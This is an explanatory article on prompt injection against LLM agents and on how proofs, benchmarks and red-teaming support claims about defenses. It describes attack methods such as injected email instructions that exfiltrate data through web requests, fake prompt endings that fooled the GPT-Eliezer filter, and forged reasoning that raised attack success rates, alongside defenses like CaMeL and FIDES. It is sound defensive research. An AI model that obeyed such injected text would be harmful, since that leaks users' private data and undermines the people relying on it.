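# Theoretical Arguments and Red-Teaming as Evidence for the Security of LLM Defenses

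## Prompt injection, its defenses, and what a security claim asserts

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM). The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, so that the model acts against the intent of its user or developer. The consequences are most serious for agents, which are LLMs that can call tools to carry out a user's task, for example to send email or open web pages. An agent that follows an injected instruction may send private data to a stranger, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer.

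The software developer Simon Willison (2022) named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside published examples in which a sentence inside a text for translation diverted the model from translating it. Researchers and companies have since proposed many defenses. Some are supported by an argument or a proof, some by a benchmark score, and some by the failure of determined attackers to break them. To weigh this evidence, a reader needs to know how the attack works and what the maker of a defense claims.

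### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose an assistant can summarize its user's email and fetch web pages. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes almost exactly this agent. A user, Alice, asks for a summary of an email while the agent has her private account number in memory. An attacker wrote the email and included an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website, with the account number as part of the web address. If the model follows the instruction, the request sends the number to the attacker's server. Alice still gets her summary and may not notice the leak.

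The weakness lies in how an application passes text to the model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the operation as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt describing the task, d is the data, and ‖ joins the two strings end to end. For the email assistant, p is the request for a summary and d is the body of the message. The model receives a single string, and whoever wrote d can include instructions in it. Text that someone other than the user or developer may have written is called untrusted content. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that inside the model there is no data or instruction, only the next token (a word or part of one).

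Developers mark the parts of a prompt by labeling the user's turn, wrapping documents in delimiters and adding warnings about what follows. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary. The model receives the labels in the same stream as everything else, and their effect depends on how well it has learned to follow them. Better training may strengthen that effect, but whether it could ever make the boundary perfect is disputed. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that it could not.

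### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have dealt with this confusion before. Many websites keep records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterized queries fixed this problem. The developer sends a command with blanks in it, and the database determines the command's structure before filling the blanks with the visitor's words, so those words can't act as a command.

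Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, group prompt injection with SQL injection, the buffer overflows of the 1990s and the cross-site scripting of the 2000s, because in each case one channel carried both control and data. They draw the lesson that changing the structure worked against the older attacks, while trying to recognize malicious input did not. Willison, who knew those attacks well, doubted within days of naming prompt injection that it would have an equivalent of the parameterized query, the structural fix for SQL injection. He wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022): "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!"

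One obstacle is that natural language, unlike SQL, has no formal rules that let a parser tell a command from a value. A model also doesn't settle the structure of a request before it processes the data. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that no one will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterized queries eliminate SQL injection.

The other obstacle is that whether text is data or an instruction depends on what the user asked for, so even a perfect label of each word's origin would not remove it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence asking the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary, that sentence is content to report, but if the user has told the agent to do whatever the document asks, the agent should follow it. A name typed into a web form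 never needs to alter the database query, whereas people often want an email to affect what their assistant does next, for instance when they ask it to reply with whatever the sender is requesting. Completely separating instructions from data would therefore make the agent less useful.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a component that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. On that view, a designer should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. The lesson about structure still applies, but the structure goes around the model, where ordinary software can enforce it.

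### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks by who carries them out. In a direct prompt injection, the system's main user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. The email to Alice is an indirect injection. Alice would be carrying out a direct injection if she typed a message to make the assistant ignore its developer's rules about which tools it may use.

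A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. NIST classes jailbreaks among direct attacks, so the categories overlap. People also use the terms loosely, which Willison (2024) objects to in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user tries to defeat the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider tries to defeat the intent of the user.

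A good record against jailbreaks gives little support to a claim about injection, because a model may refuse every request for dangerous knowledge and still fetch the attacker's page, which is usually a harmless request. For an email assistant, the indirect attack is the one to worry about. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) observes that such an assistant has the same access as its user, so the user gains nothing by attacking it.

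### Defenses in the model and around it

A model-level defense relies on a model's judgment, which developers try to improve through prompting, training or a classifier. Spotlighting is a simple example. The software marks untrusted content, and the developer prompts the model not to follow instructions found there. In the email assistant, the fetch tool remains available, so Alice's account number stays private only if the model ignores any instructions in the marked content.

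*SecPO* (2026) gives an exact description of the best that a model-level defense could achieve. Let x_clean be an input without an injection and x_inj the same input with one added. The ideal model satisfies

π_ideal(· | x_inj) = π_undefended(· | x_clean),

where π stands for the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. In words, the defended model responds to the poisoned email exactly as the undefended model would have responded to the email without the poison. The equation combines security (the injection changes nothing) with usefulness (on clean input the defense changes nothing). It is a target for training, and how near a trained model comes to it on attacks it has never met is a question for experiment.

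A system-level defense sits in ordinary software around the model and limits what the model's output can cause. Dongol's remedy for the email assistant, for example, routes every tool call through a reference monitor, a trusted component that checks each action against a policy before it takes effect. As soon as the agent reads an email, the monitor withdraws the fetch tool. The model may still follow the injected instruction and attempt the call, but the monitor denies it and the attacker receives nothing. The assistant can still summarize emails, since that never required the fetch tool. If the monitor withdrew the sending tool in the same way, however, the assistant could not send a reply after reading an email. Other system-level designs use information-flow control, which labels data by source or secrecy and blocks actions that would let the data influence or reach something it shouldn't.

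Papers differ on where to draw the line between model-level and system-level defenses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues classify filters that look for injections in a model's input or output as system-level defenses, because the filter is a separate component, but they note that such filters are heuristic and offer no guarantees. When the filter is itself a model, the safety of the whole system again depends on a model's judgment, so for the purpose of weighing evidence the filter belongs with the model-level defenses.

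### Threat models, rates and kinds of test

A threat model states what the attacker knows, controls and wants, and what counts as a successful attack. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attacker who can send the user messages and invitations, and who wants to extract confidential information, send email in the user's name, or delete and hide messages. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attacker can write anything into the data that tools return but cannot change the developer's prompt, the user's request, the model's weights or the software that executes actions. The attacker also knows every technical detail of the defense except secret credentials. Security researchers have long made this assumption because a defense that works only while its design is secret offers poor protection.

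A small change in the threat model can reverse a verdict about whether an agent is secure. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and the monitor lets a single message through only if it matches that text. The monitor therefore blocks an injected attempt to send a private value unless the value happens to equal the approved reply, in which case the reply is sent one step early. Dongol proved the agent secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, but insecure against one who can also time them, because the timing reveals whether the private value equals the reply. This supports a remark by Narisetty and colleagues that disputes about how well a defense works are often disputes about the threat model.

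Experimenters summarize their results in two main numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that a defended system still completes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. If attackers reach their goal in 50 of the 629 cases, the ASR is about 8%. The benchmark measures utility both without attacks and under attack. Under attack, a case counts toward utility only if the agent finishes the user's task with no harmful side effect. An ASR means little without the utility, because a monitor that denies every call has an ASR of zero but leaves Alice with an assistant that can do nothing.

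In a static evaluation, the testers choose the attacks in advance and do not change them in response to the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack using knowledge of the defense or its responses. Suppose the email assistant had a filter that blocked messages containing a certain suspicious phrase. The filter would score perfectly on a static test whose attacks all used that phrase, but it would fail once an attacker reworded the message to avoid it. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore consider a fixed set of attacks unsatisfactory, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new ones. Red-teaming is the broader practice in which authorized people or programs try to make a system fail in order to learn its weaknesses.

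### The logical form of a security claim

A claim that a system is secure has the form of a universal statement. Let S be the system, A a class of attackers and H a harm. The claim is then

for every attacker a in A, a cannot cause H in S.

Cryptographers express the same idea as a game. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines such a game for AI systems. It sets a condition for winning and a list of adversary powers that can each be turned on or off (inspecting the trained model, adding training data, and corrupting the text the model consults in use). Calling a system secure means that no adversary with the permitted powers wins.

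A proper claim for the email assistant might be that an attacker who can only send Alice email cannot make the assistant issue a web request that reveals her account number, however the attacker words the email and whatever they know about the defense. A stricter claim would be noninterference, which means that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret inputs. By contrast, the phrase "resistant to prompt injection" specifies neither a class of attackers nor a harm. Chang and colleagues show a failure that such a phrase can hide. A defense that restricts the influence of untrusted sources may work well within a session, but an injected rule that is saved to the assistant's long-term memory can return in a later session as if it were trusted guidance.

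A single success by an attacker within the class refutes the claim, but no number of failed attempts proves it, because the next one might work. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, states the general principle that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Failed attacks are especially weak evidence when the input is text, because the possible emails are practically endless and any test samples only a few of them.

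A successful attack refutes a security claim only if it falls within the class the claim covers. Stealing Alice's password does not refute a claim about attackers who can only send her email, though it may show that the claim was too narrow to be very reassuring. Some developers claim only that attacks rarely succeed, which a single success does not refute. Such a success still raises the question of which attacks the rate describes, since a real attacker will choose the ones that work.

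### Three grounds for confidence

An argument or proof leads from stated assumptions to the conclusion that no attacker in the class can cause the harm. It is the only one of the grounds that can cover every attacker at once. The evidence consists of a precise property, a complete list of assumptions, a derivation that others can check, and reasons to think that the running system satisfies the assumptions. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, stresses that a proof covers particular properties in a particular model of the software. In Böhme's example, researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, could not leak secrets in violation of its policy. Four years later, the Spectre attack extracted secrets by measuring small differences in the processor's timing, which the proven property did not cover. Informal arguments can fail in the same way, and they usually leave more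 of their assumptions unstated.

A benchmark score is the attack success rate (ASR) of a fixed collection of attacks against the defended system. To count as evidence, it must be reported with the system's utility and the same two figures for the undefended system, and there must be some reason to think that the attacks resemble those in the threat model. A low score supports a claim about attacks like the ones in the collection, but, as Dongol notes, it cannot show that no attack succeeds.

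A defense survives adaptive attack when capable people or programs that know how it works try to break it and fail. The evidence is a record of who attacked, what they knew, how much time and computing power they had, and what they counted as success. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should not artificially limit the attacker's computing budget, and that a defense is not robust if any one adaptive method breaks it. None of the twelve published defenses they attacked met this standard. A failed attack supports a defense only to the extent that the attackers would probably have found a weakness if one existed. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find.

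## Arguments from how a model is expected to behave

Developers often trust a defense because of how they expect the model to behave. Someone who instructs an email assistant to ignore commands in incoming mail may have no proof and few test results, but they do have an informal argument, which usually rests on three premises:

- The model can tell instructions from data.
- An attacker cannot forge the boundary between them.
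- A more capable model will detect more attacks.

All of this is plausible, since models follow labels and warnings most of the time. But to guarantee that no attacker can make the assistant leak Alice's account number, the model must recognize the boundary every time, even when someone is trying to make it fail. Growing capability is evidence that models will detect more attacks each year, but they may still miss some.

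The most developed version of the argument is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. An application wraps each piece of text in role tags, which mark whether it came from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Developers train the model to rank these roles. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) summarize the ranking in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the developer's system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model may use tool output as information but should never follow instructions in it. The attacker's email to Alice would arrive inside tool tags, so the model should report the instruction in it without obeying it.

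An attacker cannot easily forge a tag. As Ye and colleagues explain, the provider's software adds the real tags and neutralizes typed imitations, for example by breaking them into ordinary characters. This protects Alice only if the model uses the tags to identify whose words it is processing, which has to be tested experimentally.

### A second model to vet prompts

An early proposal relied on all of these premises, and its critics tested it in public. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, cofounders of Aligned AI, suggested in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* (2022) that a separate language model should read every prompt before the chatbot did. Users had been getting past ChatGPT's safeguards since the first day, mainly by asking for forbidden material indirectly, such as in a line of a story. Armstrong and Gorman expected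 OpenAI to patch some of the holes but thought the fundamental problem would remain.

In their design, the user's prompt goes first to an evaluator. If the evaluator answers yes, the prompt goes on to ChatGPT. If it answers no, the user gets an error message. The evaluator was also ChatGPT, instructed to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, and to decide whether each prompt was safe to send to a superintelligent chatbot. They warned it that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts, and told it to explain its thinking after answering.

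Armstrong and Gorman argued that this was preferable to patching because the evaluator would interpret its instructions better, and so detect more jailbreaks, as language models improved. They also suggested that a second evaluator could protect the first from manipulation.

Armstrong and Gorman reported nine test prompts. The evaluator rejected seven: requests for help with burglary, tax fraud and drug production in playful disguises, three attempts to draw out the plans of a rogue AI, and a request that ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal. It accepted a question about the time in a city and a version of the rogue-AI scene with every hint of misbehavior removed. Based on these results, they wrote that in their tests to date "this eliminates jailbreaking and effectively filters dangerous prompts".

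The same post gave a 95% probability that someone would break "this exact approach" within a week. It gave a 70% probability that variants would be useful for the safety of AI below superintelligence, and 40% for the safety of superintelligent AI. The authors said that they had not tested the evaluator thoroughly, that many prompts could probably get past it, and that they were counting on readers to experiment.

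The claim and the forecast are compatible. "Eliminates" describes results on nine prompts that the authors picked for a static evaluation, whereas the forecast concerns people who have read the evaluator's instructions and want to defeat it. A reader who remembered only "eliminates" would come away with a security claim that the authors themselves expected to fail.

### The breaks and the dispute over them

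Readers posted their attempts in the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, and these showed that the evaluator had the same weakness it was supposed to guard against. In the notation used earlier, the evaluator computes F(q₁‖d‖q₂), where q₁ contains the role and the warning, d is the user's prompt, and q₂ is the request for a verdict. The evaluator is open to prompt injection because it processes d in the same stream as its own instructions.

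Some commenters wrote prompts that seemed to end early and then continued with text resembling the evaluator's question and a favorable answer. Others presented the prompt as a system test that called for approval, or described the evaluator's character in a way that made approval the natural reply. Cruder attempts failed, and when one commenter told the evaluator to disregard its instructions and approve, it detected the manipulation.

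The first apparent successes were disputed. The commenter Beth Barnes got the evaluator to approve a prompt that asked an AI to explain its plan for taking over the world. Gorman replied that the approval appeared correct, because ChatGPT did not produce anything dangerous when given the same prompt. Gorman replied similarly to another of Barnes's prompts and to one from a different commenter.

They were applying different criteria. Barnes had defeated the evaluator if its job was to recognize a manipulative prompt, but had not yet shown a break if that required harmful output from the whole system, since ChatGPT's own safety training could still block such output after a prompt passed the filter. Barnes then posted a prompt that passed the evaluator and drew violent advice from what the comment called "raw gpt". Armstrong replied "Excellent". When another commenter objected that an attacker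 would want a particular harmful answer, not just any, Barnes posted a version designed to get one, with an extract from the result.

The objection that the approved prompts were harmless did not apply to these later examples. But they did not clearly show that a prompt could defeat both the evaluator and ChatGPT, because "raw gpt" suggests a model without ChatGPT's safety training. A threat model written in advance would have specified which of these results counted as success. The forecast was ambiguous in the same way, since "breaks this exact approach" could refer to the filter or to the system it protected.

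### What the filter cost

The evaluator also rejected a lot of harmless text. Apart from the scrubbed scene, the original tests included only one ordinary request, the question about the time. A commenter called Unnamed tried four more, including a request for birthday ideas for a ten-year-old, and the evaluator rejected all four. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter published three days after the proposal, described the method as making models safer but also more conservative.

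Barnes pointed out in the comments that OpenAI could have made its existing classifier equally conservative by adjusting the threshold. Another commenter had noticed that ChatGPT already seemed to send prompts to a separate moderation model, and people had been getting past that setup for days. To show that the new evaluator was an improvement, its designers would have needed to compare the two filters at the same false-alarm rate.

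The commenter Julian Bradshaw had some success reducing the false alarms by replacing the Yudkowsky persona with "an AI researcher" and asking for a plain yes or no. In his tests, the evaluator still rejected all the malicious examples from the post and accepted a handful of innocent requests. This was encouraging, but the malicious examples were again a fixed set.

The evaluator's explanations were also easy to read too much into. A language model writes its output in order, and each explanation came after its verdict, so it could not have contributed to that verdict. Robert Miles asked in the comments why the model had to answer before it reasoned, and Armstrong agreed that the opposite order was better. Several explanations did sound thoughtful, and Armstrong and Gorman called the one about the computer terminal "surprisingly good". But another commenter pointed out that a pretend terminal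 gives nobody access to a real machine, so the terminal verdict was itself open to question.

### Better markers

Armstrong and Gorman had anticipated attacks on the boundary. In a footnote to their post, they advised anyone implementing the idea, as a first precaution, to make sure that the user's text could not be confused with the text around it. Bradshaw did this by putting a quotation symbol at the start of every line of the prompt, and the evaluator then rejected an attack that had worked before. The attacker, a commenter called Aransentin, then wrote another prompt that got past the symbols. Another commenter also found that the symbols stopped an attack, then rewrote the attack so that it worked again.

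Armstrong next suggested that the software generate a random sequence of fifteen characters for each prompt, place it before and after the user's text, and tell the evaluator to assess the text between the two copies without following any instructions in it. If the characters are capital letters, there are 26¹⁵ (about 1.7 × 10²¹) possible sequences, so an attacker has practically no chance of guessing the right one.

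However, an attacker may not need to guess the random closing marker. A conventional parser keeps reading until it finds an exact match for the marker, regardless of the text in between. A language model has only learned to give the marker some weight, and other features of the text may outweigh it. Barnes predicted that random sequences would fail on the models of the time when prompts were long, because an attacker who knew the general format could supply enough repeated examples of a different pattern to make the model ignore the marker. Barnes did not test this prediction, but suggested limiting prompt length as a partial remedy.

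Armstrong and Gorman regarded markers as a stopgap. They thought the lasting fix was to retrain the model to treat a user's prompt as strongly typed, a programming term for values whose kind the software fixes and enforces. Armstrong hoped that retraining would make it impossible for the model to confuse user prompts with instructions. Barnes agreed with this aim but doubted that it was easy to achieve, since OpenAI had presumably already trained ChatGPT to distinguish the user's text from its own, and people could still make it fail to do so. The later work on the instruction hierarchy had the same aim.

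### Whether more AI can be the fix

Two days before Armstrong and Gorman's proposal, Willison (2022) argued in *A new AI game* that if nobody could build a safe chatbot, the public needed to know. He had already objected to such proposals in the title of a September 2022 post, *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*.

The GPT-Eliezer case shows why that might be so. The checker has to read the attacker's text, so it brings a second target into the system. It also makes mistakes at some rate, and an attacker can keep trying until one occurs. If a checker misses a proportion p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n gets through is

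1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a checker misses 1% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through in a hundred attempts. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. A parameterized query has no such error rate, because the database treats its parameters as data and doesn't run them as SQL.

Stacking checkers, as Armstrong and Gorman suggested, would help a great deal if the checkers' mistakes were unrelated. Two independent checkers that each missed 1% of attacks would both miss only one in ten thousand, so an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 1% chance of getting at least one through. But two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same attacks, and an attacker can write a prompt designed to get past both.

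The best reply is that a model cannot guarantee security but does not always need to. A provider can suspend an account after repeated suspicious prompts, so the attacker may not get a hundred attempts. Many harms are tolerable if they are rare. Developers can also use AI to find attacks before outsiders do. According to a report that Willison quoted in March 2023, OpenAI had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, in the hope that it would learn to ignore them.

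This reply is convincing for jailbreaks whose worst result is an offensive poem, but much weaker for an agent that handles private data. One successful attack on such an agent may be irreversible, and the attacker can send the same email to thousands of people without an account that anyone could suspend. Willison's slogan is therefore a sound objection to the claim that no attack will succeed, but has little force against the claim that attacks will succeed less often.

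### Whom the model takes to be speaking

The comment thread showed that attackers could cross a boundary defined only in words, but it left open whether real role tags, backed by years of training, would do better. Ye and colleagues looked inside models to find out. They distinguish two ways a model can resist an injected command. Role perception means the model recognizes that the command came from a web page and has no authority, however it is phrased. Attack memorization means the model recognizes a kind of request it learned to refuse in training. Both produce the same refusal on a benchmark, but only role perception should carry over to new attacks.

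To measure role perception they built what they call role probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity at a given token and predicts some property of that token. The researchers took ordinary web text and wrapped identical copies of each passage in the tags for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning, and its reply to the user. They then trained a probe to tell from the internal activity which tags surrounded a token. Since the words were the same in every copy, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For a token t with internal state hₜ, the score for reasoning is

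CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ),

where CoT stands for chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it replies. The researchers defined "Userness" and "Toolness" in the same way.

They first applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags in place, the reasoning passages averaged 85% CoTness and the user's text averaged 3%. When they removed every tag, the reasoning passages still scored 83%. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the same passages scored 85% for CoTness and 2% for Userness. Text that sounded like reasoning produced the internal signal that a reasoning tag normally produces.

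A larger test more closely resembled an agent reading a web page. The researchers took 200 real conversations and measured how four models represented text in a user's style, first inside user tags and then inside tool tags.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
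| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style had a far larger effect than the tags. The tags had some effect, since Userness fell and Toolness rose in every model, but if they alone determined Userness, it would be close to zero for text in tool tags.

### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion had consequences, using an attack that adds fake reasoning to a user's message or a web page. The fake reasoning imitates the target model's style and concludes that the model should comply. It makes sense for a model to rely on its own earlier reasoning, so text that passes for that reasoning gains more authority than a user's request would have.

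On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied with plain requests and standard jailbreaks at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded 60% of the time on average, with rates above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models and from 17% to 52% for the three GPT-5 models. In a second experiment, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to upload the file. An ordinary injection succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts, except against gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. Forged reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%.

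The attack's success did not seem to depend on the quality of the forged arguments. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the color of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. When the researchers had another model reword the forgeries to remove their characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The average CoTness measured by the probes also fell, from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68%.

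The scores also predicted which attacks would work before the model generated any output. Across 626 attempts with original and reworded forgeries, the success rate rose from 9% at the lowest CoTness to 90% at the highest. For ordinary injections against an agent, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied how the surrounding text described its source. Success rose from 2% at the lowest Userness to 70% at the highest. Stating plainly that the command came from the user was often enough.

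The study most weakens the premise that an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The tags were genuine throughout, but the attackers forged the text's style or stated source, which the models gave more weight than the tags. Secure tags were therefore not enough to secure the boundary. The study also weakens the premise that a model can tell instructions from data, because these models mistook text in the wrong role for a command or for their own conclusion.

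Ye and colleagues go further and write that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning the model's internal representations. Probes cannot establish this, because a probe finds one pattern that tracks the tags, and the model might hold a cleaner record of the source somewhere else and fail to use it. Rewording a forgery may also change more than its apparent role. The study probed gpt-oss-20b in detail and checked three other open-weight models. It shows that the models tested were bad at distinguishing privileged text from untrusted text, though Willison took it in June 2026 as confirmation that models cannot do so. The proofs discussed later address whether any model could do so reliably.

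### Does capability close the gap?

Later models give some support to Armstrong and Gorman's expectation that better models would catch more attacks. In a June 2026 account of their work, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. They also cite a May 2026 study in which a set of automated attacks still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 11% of cases and against GPT-5.4 in 25%. Both models have since been superseded.

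According to Ye and colleagues, the newer models seem to resist the attack by distrusting their own reasoning when it sounds unfamiliar, rather than by correctly perceiving where the text came from. If so, they have learned to recognize this attack and may be no better prepared for a different one. The researchers also consider such distrust a safety problem in its own right.

Attackers have access to better models too. Patrick Leask, commenting on the 2022 proposal, used a second copy of the Yudkowsky persona to rewrite rejected prompts until they looked less suspicious. He argued that disguising a malicious prompt is easier than detecting the intent behind an innocent-looking one. In the role-confusion study, a language model wrote the forged reasoning automatically. The premise therefore holds only if detection improves faster than disguise, which a general increase in capability doesn't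 guarantee.

Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes in a way that would depend less on the model's judgment. The software around a model can record which text came from a tool, so it could compare that record with the role the probe detects and flag any mismatch before the model responds. In their results, however, harmless text in a user's style also scored high on Userness inside tool tags, so a web page full of customer reviews might be flagged. Some attacks also succeeded even in the groups with the least role confusion, at rates of 2% and 9%, and an attacker who knew about the probe could build on those.

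## Proofs about the system around the model

A proof about an agent can assume that the model may obey any instruction it reads and still show that trusted software blocks the resulting harm, so it does not have to predict what the model will do. For Alice's email assistant, the only assumption needed about the model is that it cannot affect the outside world except by requesting tool calls. The rest of the proof concerns ordinary software, which engineers can specify exactly.

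A reference monitor usually does the blocking. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The monitor keeps a state s, which records whatever the policy depends on, such as the files the agent has read. When the agent requests a tool call t, the monitor holds the call and computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t). A policy Π then returns Allow or Block based on s′, regardless of the model's reasons for the request. If it returns Allow, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. If it returns Block, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives an error message.

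Some policies need a classifier to judge whether a message is confidential, so their decisions can be wrong when the classifier makes a mistake. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a classifier gives two messages a 45% and a 25% chance of containing protected information. A monitor that compares each figure with a 50% threshold lets both through, although the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 70%. Their method calculates an upper limit on the combined risk without assuming that the classifier's errors are independent. But the limit holds only if attackers cannot affect how often the classifier fails, which they assume. An attacker who writes the text being classified will try to make the classifier fail more often. The designs below mostly avoid the problem by basing decisions on where data came from, which software can record without interpreting the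 text.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison proposed the dual-model design in 2023. A privileged model plans the task and requests tool calls but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools, and ordinary software passes material between the two.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarize her latest email and send the summary to Bob. The privileged model sees only this request and plans three steps:

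1. Fetch the latest email and store it as E.
2. Ask the quarantined model to summarize E, and store the answer as S.
3. Send S to Bob.

The software carries out the steps, and the privileged model refers to E and S only by name. If the email contains an instruction to fetch the attacker's page, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only produce text, which the software stores as S, so the injection cannot add a fourth step.

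An injected instruction can still corrupt the quarantined model's output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that it could make the model return an empty summary. The damage is greater when the output is used as a message's address, because the attacker can then choose who receives the message.

The design can also leak secrets, as Dongol proved with a small example. The plan gives the quarantined model both Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has it write a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. An injection in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply, so the attacker receives them. This happens even though the privileged model never sees the injection and the software follows the plan exactly. Separating the models protects the choice of actions, but the data in those actions needs a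 separate defense.

### CaMeL and its tags

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) adds that protection. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before a tool runs, the interpreter applies that tool's policy, a Python function that can inspect the tags.

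*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who alters a recipient's address in a document that the agent retrieves. The plan is still to send a message, but the address is now tagged as coming from the document. A policy that accepts addresses only from Alice or her contact list will block the call.

CaMeL trusts Alice's request, the plan written from it, the interpreter, the tags and the policies, but not the quarantined model or the content it reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) objects that an attacker might trick a user into submitting a harmful request. A proof based on CaMeL's threat model would not cover that attack, because the threat model excludes it.

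The protection reduces utility. The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the figure that Tallam and Miller quote. The revised version reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The reduction may be much larger for some kinds of work. When Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL for *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, it completed 66.7% of banking tasks with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. Both configurations kept the two models, so the checks alone account for the difference.

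CaMeL's creators did not prove a security theorem for it and, according to Garby and colleagues, called formalization a "crucial direction" for further work. For the example of Alice's notes, Dongol proved that a monitor using CaMeL-style tags blocks the reply however the quarantined model behaves, because the reply depends on the notes and is therefore tagged as private. The monitor also blocks an honest reply for the same reason. The proof covers one plan and a mathematical model of the tags, but not CaMeL's actual interpreter, in which researchers have since found leaks.

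### FIDES and its labels

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also combines a quarantined model with information-flow control, but its planner chooses each action as the task proceeds. FIDES treats the user's messages, the models, the system prompt and the tool descriptions as trusted. An attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources, and can observe the effects of some tool calls.

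Every piece of data has a label with two parts. The integrity part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part lists who may read it. When the software combines data, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

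Labels are harder to track through a language model because the software cannot determine which parts of the input influenced the output. FIDES therefore gives each output the combined label of all the model's input. With this rule alone, a single untrusted email would make all the agent's later requests untrusted.

FIDES limits this effect by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns an email, the software compares the email's label with the conversation's label. If adding the email would make the conversation less trusted, the software stores the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or query the quarantined model about it, and the answer goes into a new variable with a combined label. The planner can also read a variable's contents, but then the conversation takes on that variable's label.

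The check occurs immediately before each tool call. One policy permits a consequential action only if trusted data produced the request and its arguments. Another permits the agent to send information only if every recipient may read it. Developers can also set different rules for different arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body. Alice's summary can then go to Bob, even though an attacker may have distorted it.

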